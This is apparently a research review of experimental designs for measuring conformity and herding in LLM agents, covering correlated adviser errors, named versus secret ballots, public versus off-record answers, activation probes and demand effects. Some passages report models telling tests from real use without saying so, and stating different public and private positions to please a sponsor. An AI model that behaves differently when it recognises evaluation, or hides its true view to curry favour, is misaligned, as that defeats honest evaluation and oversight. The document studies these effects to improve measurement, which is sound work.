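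In one treatment, the price was slow to reflect what earlier traders knew, so following them could be profitable. Hansen and Lee report that this was true for 37% of the agents' decisions, but the agents never followed the crowd.

The agents' explanations suggest why. In one case, four of six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, which would have been correct with no trading history. The correct values given the history were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal. When Hansen and Lee gave the agents extra guidance on making optimal decisions, the agents followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, which was more than half of the cases where doing so was profitable.

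The unguided agents seem to have left the history out of their calculations, which may be why they look independent. An experimenter should therefore check that an agent can use the history before drawing conclusions from its refusal to follow.

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM agents did respond to both kinds of evidence, but unevenly. Each agent saw earlier buyers' decisions and a private message about a car, then decided whether to buy it. The agents reacted too little to messages that supported what they already believed and too much to messages that contradicted it. They therefore ignored their own signal only when the public consensus was stronger than Bayes' rule requires. This is the reverse of the legal result, although the private signals in the two studies were very different. Another LLM had written the messages about the car and tailored them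 to each buyer, so, unlike a coloured ball, they may have been more persuasive than their stated accuracy warranted.

### When the advisers share a model

So far the advisers' errors have been independent, because the experimenter gave each one a separate signal. If the advisers are AI agents that reason their way to answers, they may make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model reading the same material. Their agreement is then weaker evidence, and the Bayesian benchmark has to account for that.

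Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity with the same error variance *v*, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{v}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, three agents count as 1.5, and no number of agents can count as more than 2.

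In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) shows that this discount is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and equal correlations, and tests it by having a small LLM estimate a fictional company's revenue from memos. When Bara treated 32 readings of one memo as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true figure only 26% of the time. With 16 readings of 16 separate memos, they contained it 93% of the time. The low coverage in this experiment came from having the model read the same memo repeatedly, and using the same model for every reading did little harm by itself.

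The correlation has two sources, because the memo can be wrong and the model can misread it in the same way each time. The memo's error had a variance of about 2,519 and the reading error about 5,108, and the reading errors had a correlation of 0.72. Together these give

$$r=\frac{2519+0.72\times5108}{2519+5108}\approx0.81$$

Ten readings of one memo are therefore worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.81), or about 1.2 independent ones.

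Urn guesses are choices between two answers, so the formula is only an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Suppose three advisers agree, the correlation between their being right is 0.6, and the agent's own signal, also right 65% of the time, points the other way. By the formula, the three count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.6) = 1.36 independent reports, which makes their answer 55.6% likely. The exact figures are 1.27 reports and 54.2%. An experimenter who assumed the reports were independent would expect 77.5%.

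That mistake would reverse the interpretation. A perfectly rational agent would answer 54.2% and appear to give public evidence only 0.42 of its proper weight, while an agent that counted the same evidence three times would answer 77.5% and appear to be a perfect Bayesian.

The formula is less accurate when advisers disagree. Shao and colleagues show that a two-to-one split among three such advisers is worth exactly one report at any correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.6, applying the formula's discount for three advisers to the majority's lead of one would value the same split at less than half a report.

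They also tested whether recent models allow for the correlation. Each prompt contained six reports, three from each of two sources, and all the numbers needed for the calculation. The table shows the weight the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Effective-number formula | 1.88 | 1.36 |
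| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Opus and Sol were almost exactly right. At a correlation of 0.6, Haiku gave agreeing reports 1.7 times their proper weight, more than the 1.55 in the legal task. The prompt asked the model to combine reports and did not place it on a panel of colleagues, so overweighting of this size is weak evidence of a social motive. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain much of their difference from Opus and Sol. The near-perfect scores came from prompts that spell out the whole calculation, and a model that recognises a textbook problem may behave differently elsewhere.

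Experimenters who use live advisers need to measure the correlation between the agents' errors. They can ask each agent questions with known answers before it sees anyone else's, and check how often the agents are wrong together. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, collected such private answers from groups of three small open models working on a logic puzzle. By their counts, all three agents gave the same answer in 1,785 of 5,700 runs, and that answer was right 30% of the time, barely more often than a single agent's answer (29%).

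Mixing different models helps only to the extent that it makes the agents' mistakes differ. In Tak and colleagues' study, mixed teams gained more from discussion because they began with a wider range of answers, and the mix of models had no detectable effect beyond that. Agents from different companies may still make the same mistake, so their private answers are a better guide to *r* than the names of their models.

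## Varying the audience for AI agents

To test AI agents for conformity pressure, an experimenter has to vary their audience. Experiments with people used partitions, push buttons and unsigned sheets to do this. With a language model, changing a single sentence can be enough, because the prompt describes the audience just as it describes the urn.

It is less obvious why an audience should matter to a model. Many agents keep no memory of a group once the run ends, so the group's disapproval can't affect them later. But models learn from text in which people often agree with the boss, and developers may train them on ratings that favour agreeable answers. Either could make an agent answer differently in front of others.

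An agent can have several kinds of audience, and each one tends to bring something else into the experiment with it.

| Audience | Why the agent might agree | What may change by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Peers who see a named answer | They may disapprove of dissent | Peers who answer later could learn from the agent, which gives it a reason to report fresh evidence |
| An evaluator | A good review may depend on getting along | The evaluator may prefer accuracy or independence |
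| Future partners | Disagreement may spoil later work | Familiar partners may seem more trustworthy |
| Developers who read a log | They may want cooperative agents | They can usually read the "private" answers too |

Developers are the hardest audience to remove, because experimenters record every answer and a model may assume this even when told otherwise. A private answer is therefore private only from the peers, much as Asch's participants who wrote down their answers hid them from the group but not from him. An experimenter can keep this audience the same in every condition or vary it deliberately, for example by stating in half of the prompts that a developer will read the answer.

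### A named or a secret ballot

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version of this test in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. The prompt describes a meeting of 20 people who will vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It tells the model that it privately prefers one, such as the apple, and that the people it has informally asked all prefer the other. The two versions of the prompt differ only in one sentence, which says either that the ballot is named, so every other member can see how the model voted, or that it is secret.

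Bito and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 120 repeats per condition. They also swapped the fruits and averaged the results to cancel out any bias toward one fruit. Three further comparisons changed other sentences.

| Change in the prompt | Models that followed their peers more |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | 4 of 6 (all but GPT-5.1 and Llama 8B) |
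| The named vote counts in a performance review | 5 of 6 (all but Llama 8B) |
| The peers are regular teammates, not temporary collaborators | 4 of 6 (all but the two Llamas) |
| The peers have seen the room's wall colour and lighting | 5 of 6 (all but Llama 8B) |

The first row is the most useful because the peers' opinions and knowledge are the same in both versions. Four models followed their peers more when others could see their vote, which is evidence that they responded to the audience. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but followed its peers much more when the vote counted in its performance review, so a model that hardly responds to one audience may still respond to another.

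The other audience comparisons are more confounded. In the third row, the teammates have worked with the model before and will do so again, while the temporary collaborators are strangers it will never meet again. The model might therefore follow its teammates because it trusts them more, rather than because it will have to keep working with them. In the second row, the comparison prompt states that the vote will not count in a review. That reassurance may make dissent easier and explain some of the difference.

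### How much the fruit vote can tell us

Joining the majority is often reasonable when there is no correct answer. A person who slightly prefers apples may vote for bananas because four colleagues want them, and she would do the same in secret. This considerate motive could explain much of the tendency to follow the majority under the secret ballot, but it doesn't explain why attaching names to votes increased that tendency.

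Voting for the apple may also have little effect on the outcome. With four known banana voters, the model's vote can make or break a tie about 24% of the time if the other 15 people vote at random, and much less often if most of them also prefer bananas. Since the model has so little to gain by dissenting, even a slight wish to agree could determine its vote. This makes the experiment sensitive to such a wish, as a tie trial is, but neither reveals much about how strong the wish is.

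The model's preference is also only a line in the prompt. The model loses nothing by dropping it, and we don't know whether the same model would drop a conclusion it had reached from evidence. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) tried to strengthen assigned opinions by first checking them in a separate private call, where each agent stated its opinion. Groups of 20 agents then discussed a policy that 16 of them were prompted to oppose. These opponents failed to express opposition in public 64 to 94% of the time, depending on the model. However, their prompts also told them that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed that goal, along with the claim that most others supported the policy, the range was still 52 to 92%.

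The private check confirms that an agent can repeat the opinion it was given, but not that it has any stake in that opinion. YS also counted neutral remarks as conformity, so an agent that discussed the policy without taking a side counted as hiding its view.

The 120 repeats in the fruit vote also contain much less information than 120 separate observations would. Bito and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0 for three models and 0.1 for the two Llamas (they couldn't set it for GPT-5.1). At 0, a model gives its most probable answer almost every time. Suppose naming the ballot raises the probability of "banana" from 49% to 51%. At temperature 0, the rate of following could jump from 0% to 100%, making a real but tiny effect look large. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help, but a higher temperature and many different decisions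 would.

Llama 70B already followed its peers 100% of the time under the named ballot, so a continuing relationship could not increase that rate. Llama 8B didn't respond to the audience or to better-informed peers, so it may not have been using the sentences about its peers at all. Its lack of response to the named ballot is therefore only weak evidence that pressure doesn't affect it.

### Do the two motives look different inside the model?

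Bito and colleagues also recorded the residual stream of Llama 70B, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, just before the model produced its vote. At each layer, they subtracted the numbers under the secret ballot from those under the named ballot to get a vector for the effect of the audience. They also subtracted the numbers for uninformed peers from those for informed peers to get a vector for the effect of evidence.

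In roughly the first 25 layers, the two vectors had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in broadly opposite directions. Their similarity rose rapidly in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. Bito and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms.

That may be true, but the comparison would probably have found a difference anyway, because one vector comes from changing a sentence about ballots and the other from changing a sentence about walls and lighting. A model has to represent those sentences differently to understand them, even if neither affects its vote. A better test would use several differently worded sentences about audiences and several about evidence, then check whether each vector resembles the others in its own set more than those in the other set. Researchers could also add the audience vector to a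 run with a secret ballot. If the model then votes as it would in public, the vector is related to conformity and not just to the word "ballot".

### Asking the same agent twice

With language models, unlike with people, an experimenter can copy everything an agent has read and ask the same question in two separate calls, one where the answer is public and one where it is private. Neither call includes the answer from the other.

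Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, varied the audience for ten models. Two agents discussed a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a manuscript over five rounds. At each turn, an agent stated its position both in public and off the record, where the other agent would never see it. Only the public statement became part of the discussion.

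In some runs, the prompt gave the first agent a reason to please the second, such as a debt to a sponsor or a grant that depended on future cooperation. The first agent's public and private positions then differed 39.9% of the time, with rates ranging from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They differed 2.8% of the time when the prompt described only the agents' roles, and 0.5% when it added context that supported the first agent's own position.

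The ten models averaged 45.6% when the prompt described a shared past and 34.1% when it described a shared future. The prospect of future dealings doesn't seem necessary for an agent to change its public position.

This design isolates the effect of audience better than the fruit vote does, because both answers follow the same discussion and the same description of the relationship. The phrase "off the record" may still invite a franker-sounding answer. The phrase alone can't fully explain the result, since it produced almost no difference in the baseline runs, but a model may add frankness only when the prompt has given it something to be frank about. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore treat the private answer as an output for a different audience, not as the model's true belief.

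Other studies use "private" for comparisons that change more than the audience. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a solo baseline, the decisions agents make before they see any comments from their peers. Accuracy for one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 77.0% in private to 29.2% in public. But the agents gave their public answers after seeing comments that hinted at a wrong decision, so their information changed along with the setting.

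A separate call can also reveal more agreement in private than in public. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question while three of them kept pushing the same false answer. The other seven gave that answer in private after 51.6% of their turns, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Conformity pressure would produce the opposite pattern. Part of the gap arises because the agents were asked for an answer in private but could ignore the subject in chat. Still, repetition had changed their answers even when no other agent would see them, so they do not seem to have privately kept to the correct answer.

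The timing of the private answer matters too. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, count an agent as withholding dissent when its private answer in one round differs from the majority's and its public answer in the next round matches it. But this measure would also count an agent that the majority had persuaded between the two answers. They also collect a private answer in the same round as the public one, which helps to separate persuasion from withheld dissent. Suppose that agents who privately disagree in one round publicly join the majority in the next in 60% of cases, and that in 70% of those the new private answer also matches the majority's. Then only 18% of cases combine public agreement with private dissent.

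### Notes, probabilities and activations

An experimenter could instead ask the agent to write a private note before it answers. The note, unlike an answer given in a separate call, stays in the agent's context and may affect its public answer, as writing on an erasable pad affected the answers of Deutsch and Gerard's students.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) shows that letting an agent see its own earlier answer can greatly change how often it conforms. Agents first answered a factual question alone, then saw three scripted peers give the same wrong answer, and then answered again. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89% when that answer was replaced with the words "(answer submitted)". The same replacement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 90% to 71%. The earlier answer was part of the shared transcript, so a private note might have less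 influence, but an experimenter can't assume that it has none or predict whether it would raise or lower conformity.

Token probabilities avoid this problem because the agent writes nothing extra. They also show small changes that a count of answers at temperature 0 would miss or exaggerate. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* uses them to measure how far each prompt moves a model towards a wrong option, by comparing the probabilities of the option letters before and after. But the probabilities describe the answer the model is about to give in that setting, so if the prompt describes a public vote, they measure the public answer more precisely but don't measure a private one.

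Researchers can also look for a private answer in a model's internal activations. Ni and Zou first tried to read the agent's preferred option at the moment it answered. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, regardless of what it thought. The activations should still have contained the agent's own letter, but the method ranked it first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

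Ni and Zou therefore looked for an unstated step in the agent's reasoning. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They tested whether the agent still represents Spain internally when its peers all say Rome and it gives in. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activity into the words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the unstated step was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place.

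| Model | Gave in | Unstated step, own answer visible | Unstated step, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The first column of results covers agents that could see their earlier answer. The last two columns cover only agents that gave in, and show that many of these agents still represented a step towards their original answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening that step sometimes restored the original answer.

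This doesn't prove that the agent is insincere. A person who decides that three colleagues must be right about Rome can still remember that she was thinking of Spain. The agent may likewise work out the step from the question and then give more weight to its peers. Ni and Zou didn't vary the audience, so their results are consistent with both informational influence and conformity pressure. A low reading is even weaker evidence about sincerity, because the reading fell to between 0.00 and 0.25 when the coordinator dictated the answer, although the instruction gave the agents no reason to change their minds.

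### Why written reasoning is not enough

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reveal why they agreed with the group. An agent that writes "the others have probably noticed something" appears to be following evidence, and one that writes "I don't want to cause trouble" appears to be under pressure. However, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reports that models' explanations rarely mentioned the pressure that had influenced them. Asch's subjects were also unreliable in explaining their motives, even though no experimenter could read their thoughts.

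An agent's stated reasoning can also include a motive that did not affect its answer. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' promotion scenario, one agent explained off the record that it had sided with the committee to honour its sponsor's influence. But the prompt had just described the sponsor, and the model could have used that description to construct a plausible explanation when asked for one. Better evidence that the relationship influenced agents is that their public and private positions seldom differed when the prompt mentioned no such relationship.

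Asking models for their reasoning can also change their behaviour. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asking for reasoning halved the rate at which models followed unlabelled peers. An experimenter who wants to read the reasoning therefore has to request it in every condition.

### Blue and green groups

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tests whether the identity of a model's peers affects its answers. Twelve open-weight models answered questions after seven peers had all given the same wrong answer. The researchers gave some peers the same group label as the model and others a different one. The groups were AI and human, the model's own family and GPT, or simply blue and green.

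| Grouping | Unlabelled peers | In-group peers | Out-group peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Average, with written reasoning | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The blue and green groups are the most useful for separating evidence from other influences. A model might have reason to think that AI systems or members of its own family are better at some questions, but a colour that the experimenter assigned without explanation has no bearing on accuracy. A model that used only the evidence should therefore have followed both colours equally often. The tested model followed its own colour 12 percentage points more often than the other.

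Most of that gap comes from rejecting the other group. The model followed the other colour 9 points less often and its own only 3 points more often. With written reasoning, the effect was much smaller but still present, with rates of 8.0% and 4.8% for the two colours. The averages for all three groupings no longer differed significantly from the unlabelled baseline.

When one peer from the other group gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time on average instead of 16.7%. Extra evidence for the right answer should have made them follow the majority less. Perhaps that peer made the boundary between the groups more prominent, or the models treated an outsider's answer as evidence that the answer was wrong.

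None of this isolates conformity pressure, because the researchers never changed who would see the model's answer. A model can favour its own group without seeking its approval. It may have learned from human writing that people trust their own side, and so overestimate what blue peers know, which would be informational influence based on a mistaken belief. Or it may have learned to repeat what its own group says without estimating anyone's accuracy.

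Varying both the peers' group labels and whether the agent's answer is named or secret would help separate approval-seeking from reliance on peers' accuracy. If approval-seeking leads a blue agent to follow blue peers more than green ones, that gap should grow when the peers can see its answer. If the agent instead treats blue peers as more accurate, the gap should be about the same when its answer is secret. Asking a separate copy of the agent how accurate each group is would provide another check.

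### Words with similar and different meanings

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, changed the answer that the crowd gave. They gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled each gap 100 times in its own words. It then chose between the word it had given most often and an alternative, with two unsuitable words as fillers. It made this choice first alone and then after up to ten other "participants" had all picked whichever of the pair it chose less often when alone.

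When ten participants chose a word other than the model's favourite, the share of the model's choices for that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model had often used the word itself. The rise was 30 points for unused words with nearly the same meaning as the favourite, 24 for words with a somewhat similar meaning, and 0 for words with a very different one. For instance, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" to describe a view when alone, but always did after five participants had chosen "spectacular". It never chose "obstructed" to describe the view in the stories that had motivated the hikers, however many participants had chosen that word.

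Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran the models at temperature 1 and collected 100 answers in each condition. This repeated sampling is a strength of the experiment because it let them measure gradual changes that they would have missed with the fruit vote. They label the shift towards words the model already used "informational" and the shift towards new words "normative", but they don't claim that the models felt social pressure.

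The design doesn't justify the labels, because closeness of meaning changes how good an answer is but not who will see it. Evidence alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose the ten choices multiply the odds that any word is the best by 20. A plausible word with a 20% chance of being the best would rise to 83%, while an absurd word with a 0.1% chance would rise to only about 2%.

Conformity pressure could produce the pattern too. An agent that wanted to fit in would give up very little by writing "spectacular", but would have to write nonsense to agree on "obstructed". The results are useful for choosing answers in other experiments, because if the words are too far apart, no agent will follow the others, whatever the audience. They show how far the models will go to match the others, but not why.

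### A trial that changes only who sees the answer

The urn task avoids several of these problems. The private ball gives the agent evidence of known strength in place of an assigned taste, and the agent earns a point for accuracy and casts no vote. A suitable trial would run as follows:

1. The agent draws a blue ball, which makes urn B twice as likely as urn A. Three advisers have guessed A in private without drawing a ball, and the prompt states this clearly. They will make no further choices, so the agent can't help them by reporting its own evidence.
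2. The prompt states that the agent's name and answer will go to the three advisers, to three agents who don't know what the advisers guessed, or to nobody. The rest of the text is identical.
3. The agent names an urn. Each version runs in a fresh context.
4. Separate copies of the agent report the probability of A, what the advisers knew and who will see the answer. The prompt presents these replies as visible to none of the agents in the task.

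The main comparison is between an audience of the advisers and an audience of three agents who don't know the advisers' guesses. Both audiences are the same size and see the agent's answer with its name attached, but only the advisers would know if the agent had contradicted them. An agent that only becomes more careful when watched should behave the same way in front of both. The version with no audience shows whether being watched matters at all.

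The agents may almost never follow uninformed advisers in any version, because copying them is plainly a mistake. The experimenter should add a tie trial, in which one adviser did draw a ball and guessed A, so that even a weak response to the audience can show up. The informed and uninformed advisers should appear in separate trials, each run with all three audiences.

The experimenter should change the urn labels and ball colours from trial to trial and describe each audience in several wordings in case the model is reacting to a particular phrase. The number of scenarios matters more than the number of repeats. Suppose the audience's effect on the chance of answering A varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Detecting an average effect of 5 points with 80% probability takes about (2.8 × 20/5)², or 126 scenarios, provided the experimenter samples each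 one often enough to measure that chance well.

The same trial can test other audiences if the experimenter changes only who receives the answer. An evaluator should see the agent's answer and the advisers' guesses but not the correct urn, because knowing it would give the agent another reason to be accurate. To test future partners, the prompt should describe the same advisers and history and change only whether the agent will work with them again. To test developers, the prompt can say either that a developer will read the answer or that a program will score and delete the answer, as long as the program really does so.

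If the agent answers A more often when the advisers will see its answer, but its separate copies still give A a probability of about one third, the audience has changed the agent's answer without changing its stated belief, as expected under conformity pressure. If the probability rises too, the likely explanation is either that the sentence about the audience changed how the agent judges the evidence or that the agent doesn't treat its private replies as private.

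## Ruling out recognition of the experiment and obedience to its wording

An agent may agree with its advisers more often when they will see its answer for reasons other than seeking their approval. Language models' training data includes descriptions of Asch's experiments and their results, so an agent that recognises the set-up may imitate the participants. It may also infer from the sentence about the audience that it should take the other voters into account, because prompts seldom mention that a vote is visible unless it matters.

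Keeping the rest of the prompt the same doesn't rule out recognition of the experiment or obedience to its wording. An agent that recognises the experiment both with and without an audience can still behave differently between the two, because textbooks teach that people conform more in public. By acting out that theory, the agent would produce the difference the experimenter is looking for.

Human participants can also change their behaviour to suit what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large these effects can be by deliberately changing what participants believed the researchers wanted. Across 11 classic tasks, their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 6.5 percentage points for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. A review,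 *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them. AI agents may need more care, since just naming the experiment has changed one model's behaviour by more than 80 points.

### How often models recognise these experiments

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 LLM simulations of social behaviour. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the instructions and guessed each study's purpose and expected result. They were right in 65.2% of cases. In about 84% of the studies of conformity and peer influence, at least half of the models recognised the purpose.

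A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not think about it while doing the task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for the broader skill of telling tests from real use. Given one transcript of a test and one of real use, its 12 models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also notes that models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reasoning that never mentions Asch is weak evidence that the agent didn't think of him.

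The effect of recognition can be hard to separate from the effects of other changes to an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* includes a rerun of a herding experiment whose prompt had stated how many other agents chose each answer. The rerun replaced this tally with a round-table discussion, which made the experiment harder to identify. The odds that an agent would change its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original as in the rerun. But a tally is clearer evidence than a conversation, so weaker informational influence could explain part of the difference.

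### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing only whether the prompt names the experiment. Five scripted peers gave the same wrong answer before the model answered. Half of the prompts described the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and the rest described it as a routine group task.

Bose also varied the content, using either Asch's lines or invented strings of symbols that the model had to match. Some prompts added a one-sentence persona, either agreeable ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or disagreeable. The three models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, all of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

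The table shows how often each model followed the wrong majority, based on 120 answers per cell.

| Model | Content | Unnamed, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented strings | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented strings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
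| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented strings | 0.0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

With no persona, gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority until the prompt named the experiment, and then it followed it on 83.3% of the line trials. When it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it to go with the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment had almost no effect by itself on either Llama model.

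Under the agreeable persona, Llama 70B followed the majority on 46.2% of line trials but only 3.8% of trials with invented strings, which suggests that it had learned something specific to Asch's lines. gpt-oss-120B kept most of its effect with the invented strings, so it may have learned more generally how subjects in such experiments behave. The strings were harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10% of them wrong when answering alone, and Bose's correction for solo errors only partly accounts for this added difficulty. Still, errors of that size are too small to explain a drop of 42 points.

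The persona results also show how strongly models respond to wording. A sentence about valuing group harmony is close to an instruction to agree. The disagreeable persona, described as "comfortable disagreeing with others", eliminated conformity in all three models.

### Did the name work as an instruction?

The phrase "conformity experiment" names the behaviour the experimenter is looking for, so gpt-oss-120B may have read it as a request to conform. Bose's results for other biases count against the simplest version of this idea, that the model acts out any bias it sees named. The same model showed no sunk-cost effect (the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it), even when the prompt named the study. However, those prompts also stated that continuing had poor prospects, which may have outweighed the name.

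Bose suggests testing this with wrong labels but has not yet done so. The prompt could describe the line task as a study of anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. If gpt-oss-120B still followed the majority, mentioning any psychology study might be enough to produce the effect. If it stopped, the effect probably depends on the correct label. A further comparison would separate the effect of naming a famous study from that of hinting at the expected behavior. One prompt could mention only "Solomon Asch's 1956 study", and another could say "a study of whether people go along with a group" without naming him.

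The zeros in the unnamed condition don't show that these models are immune to conformity pressure. One of gpt-oss-120B's answers described the correct line as 15 units long, so the prompt evidently gave the lengths as numbers. The models ignored five unanimous witnesses when the evidence was that clear, so the task left little room for informational influence either. Bose also didn't vary who would see the answer. A model that recognised the unnamed experiment could also have answered correctly to show its independence.

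The study covers only three models, all older and weaker than today's best, and each kind of content came from one fixed scenario. It is good evidence that a label can produce apparent conformity in some models, but it can't show how common this is.

### When a sentence about the audience works as a hint

Some simulations explicitly prompt agents to show the behaviour under study. In one fake-news simulation, agents were told to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When *The PIMMUR Principles* removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

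The ballot experiment by Bito and colleagues is subtler, because its key sentence states only whether others can see the vote. Even though a model receives only words, responding to an audience is different from responding to a sentence about one, because the two explanations predict different behaviour when the audience wants something else.

The prompt can add that the advisers think less of people who copy them. An agent that seeks their approval should then follow them less when they will see its answer, while one that takes "visible" as a cue to agree should still follow them more. The added sentence is also a cue, but against copying, so the private version must include it too. An agent that merely obeys this cue will copy less in both versions, whereas one that wants approval should copy less only in the public version.

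### A checklist for AI subjects

| Control | What to do | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Invented task | Turn the urns into two suppliers, one shipping two matt parts for every glossy one and the other the reverse | The agent recalls a famous task |
| Unnamed paradigm | Leave out "Asch", "conformity" and "experiment", and ask separate copies what the study is about | The agent acts out a known result |
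| Wrong label | Call the task a study of something else | The label directs the answer |
| Several wordings | Describe each audience in different ways, including a plain list of recipients | The agent reacts to one phrase |
| Irrelevant sentence | Replace the key sentence with one of the same length and form that has no bearing on the answer | Any added sentence changes the answer |
| Comprehension check | Ask separate copies what the advisers knew and who will see the answer | The agent missed or disbelieved the manipulation |
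| Solo baseline | Keep the label, persona and task, but remove the peers | The agent makes the same mistakes alone |
| Refusals | Count them separately in every condition | The answers that remain are a biased sample |

The experimenter should also report every wording tried, including those abandoned, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends. Otherwise, they could easily try ten descriptions of an audience and publish only the one that worked.

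Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used an irrelevant sentence as a control. They gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about an employee who discovers colleagues' misconduct and asked it to complete a sentence about why he acted as he did. The model mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised this to between 55% and 93%, depending on what he did. When the added sentence was instead about moving an armchair in his apartment, the rate was between 0% and 7%, so the increase depended on the grudge and not just on the extra text.

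Refusals can create a difference between private and public answers even if no agent changes its mind. Suppose 40 of 100 agents follow the crowd in private and 60 dissent. In public, the same 40 follow, but 24 of the dissenters refuse to answer. If the experimenter drops the refusals, the rate of following rises from 40% to 40/76, or 53%. A cautious experimenter would report the rate with all refusals counted as dissent (40%) and with all counted as following (64%).

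Such uneven refusals do occur. Bose also asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In one version that named the study, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona but only about 2% with either persona. Bose's software initially classified the refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

### Testing the design on agents with known motives

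The checklist rules out rival explanations but doesn't show that the design can identify the right one. An experimenter could test this by running the design on agents whose reason for following others is already known, much as chemists check an instrument on a sample whose contents they know. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

The experimenter would instruct one agent to care only about naming the right urn. A second would care only about the approval of people who see its answer, and would name the urn its own ball suggests when no approval is at stake. Two more would imitate the rival explanations. One would treat any mention of an audience as a cue to agree, and the other would act out Asch's result. The table shows what each agent should do when the advisers name a different urn from the one its ball suggests.

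| Agent | Informed advisers, private answer | Uninformed advisers, who see the answer | Uninformed advisers, but only outsiders see the answer | Uninformed advisers, who see the answer and dislike copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows evidence | Agrees | Dissents | Dissents | Dissents |
| Seeks approval | Dissents | Agrees | Dissents | Dissents |
| Takes an audience as a cue | Dissents | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
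| Acts out Asch's result | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

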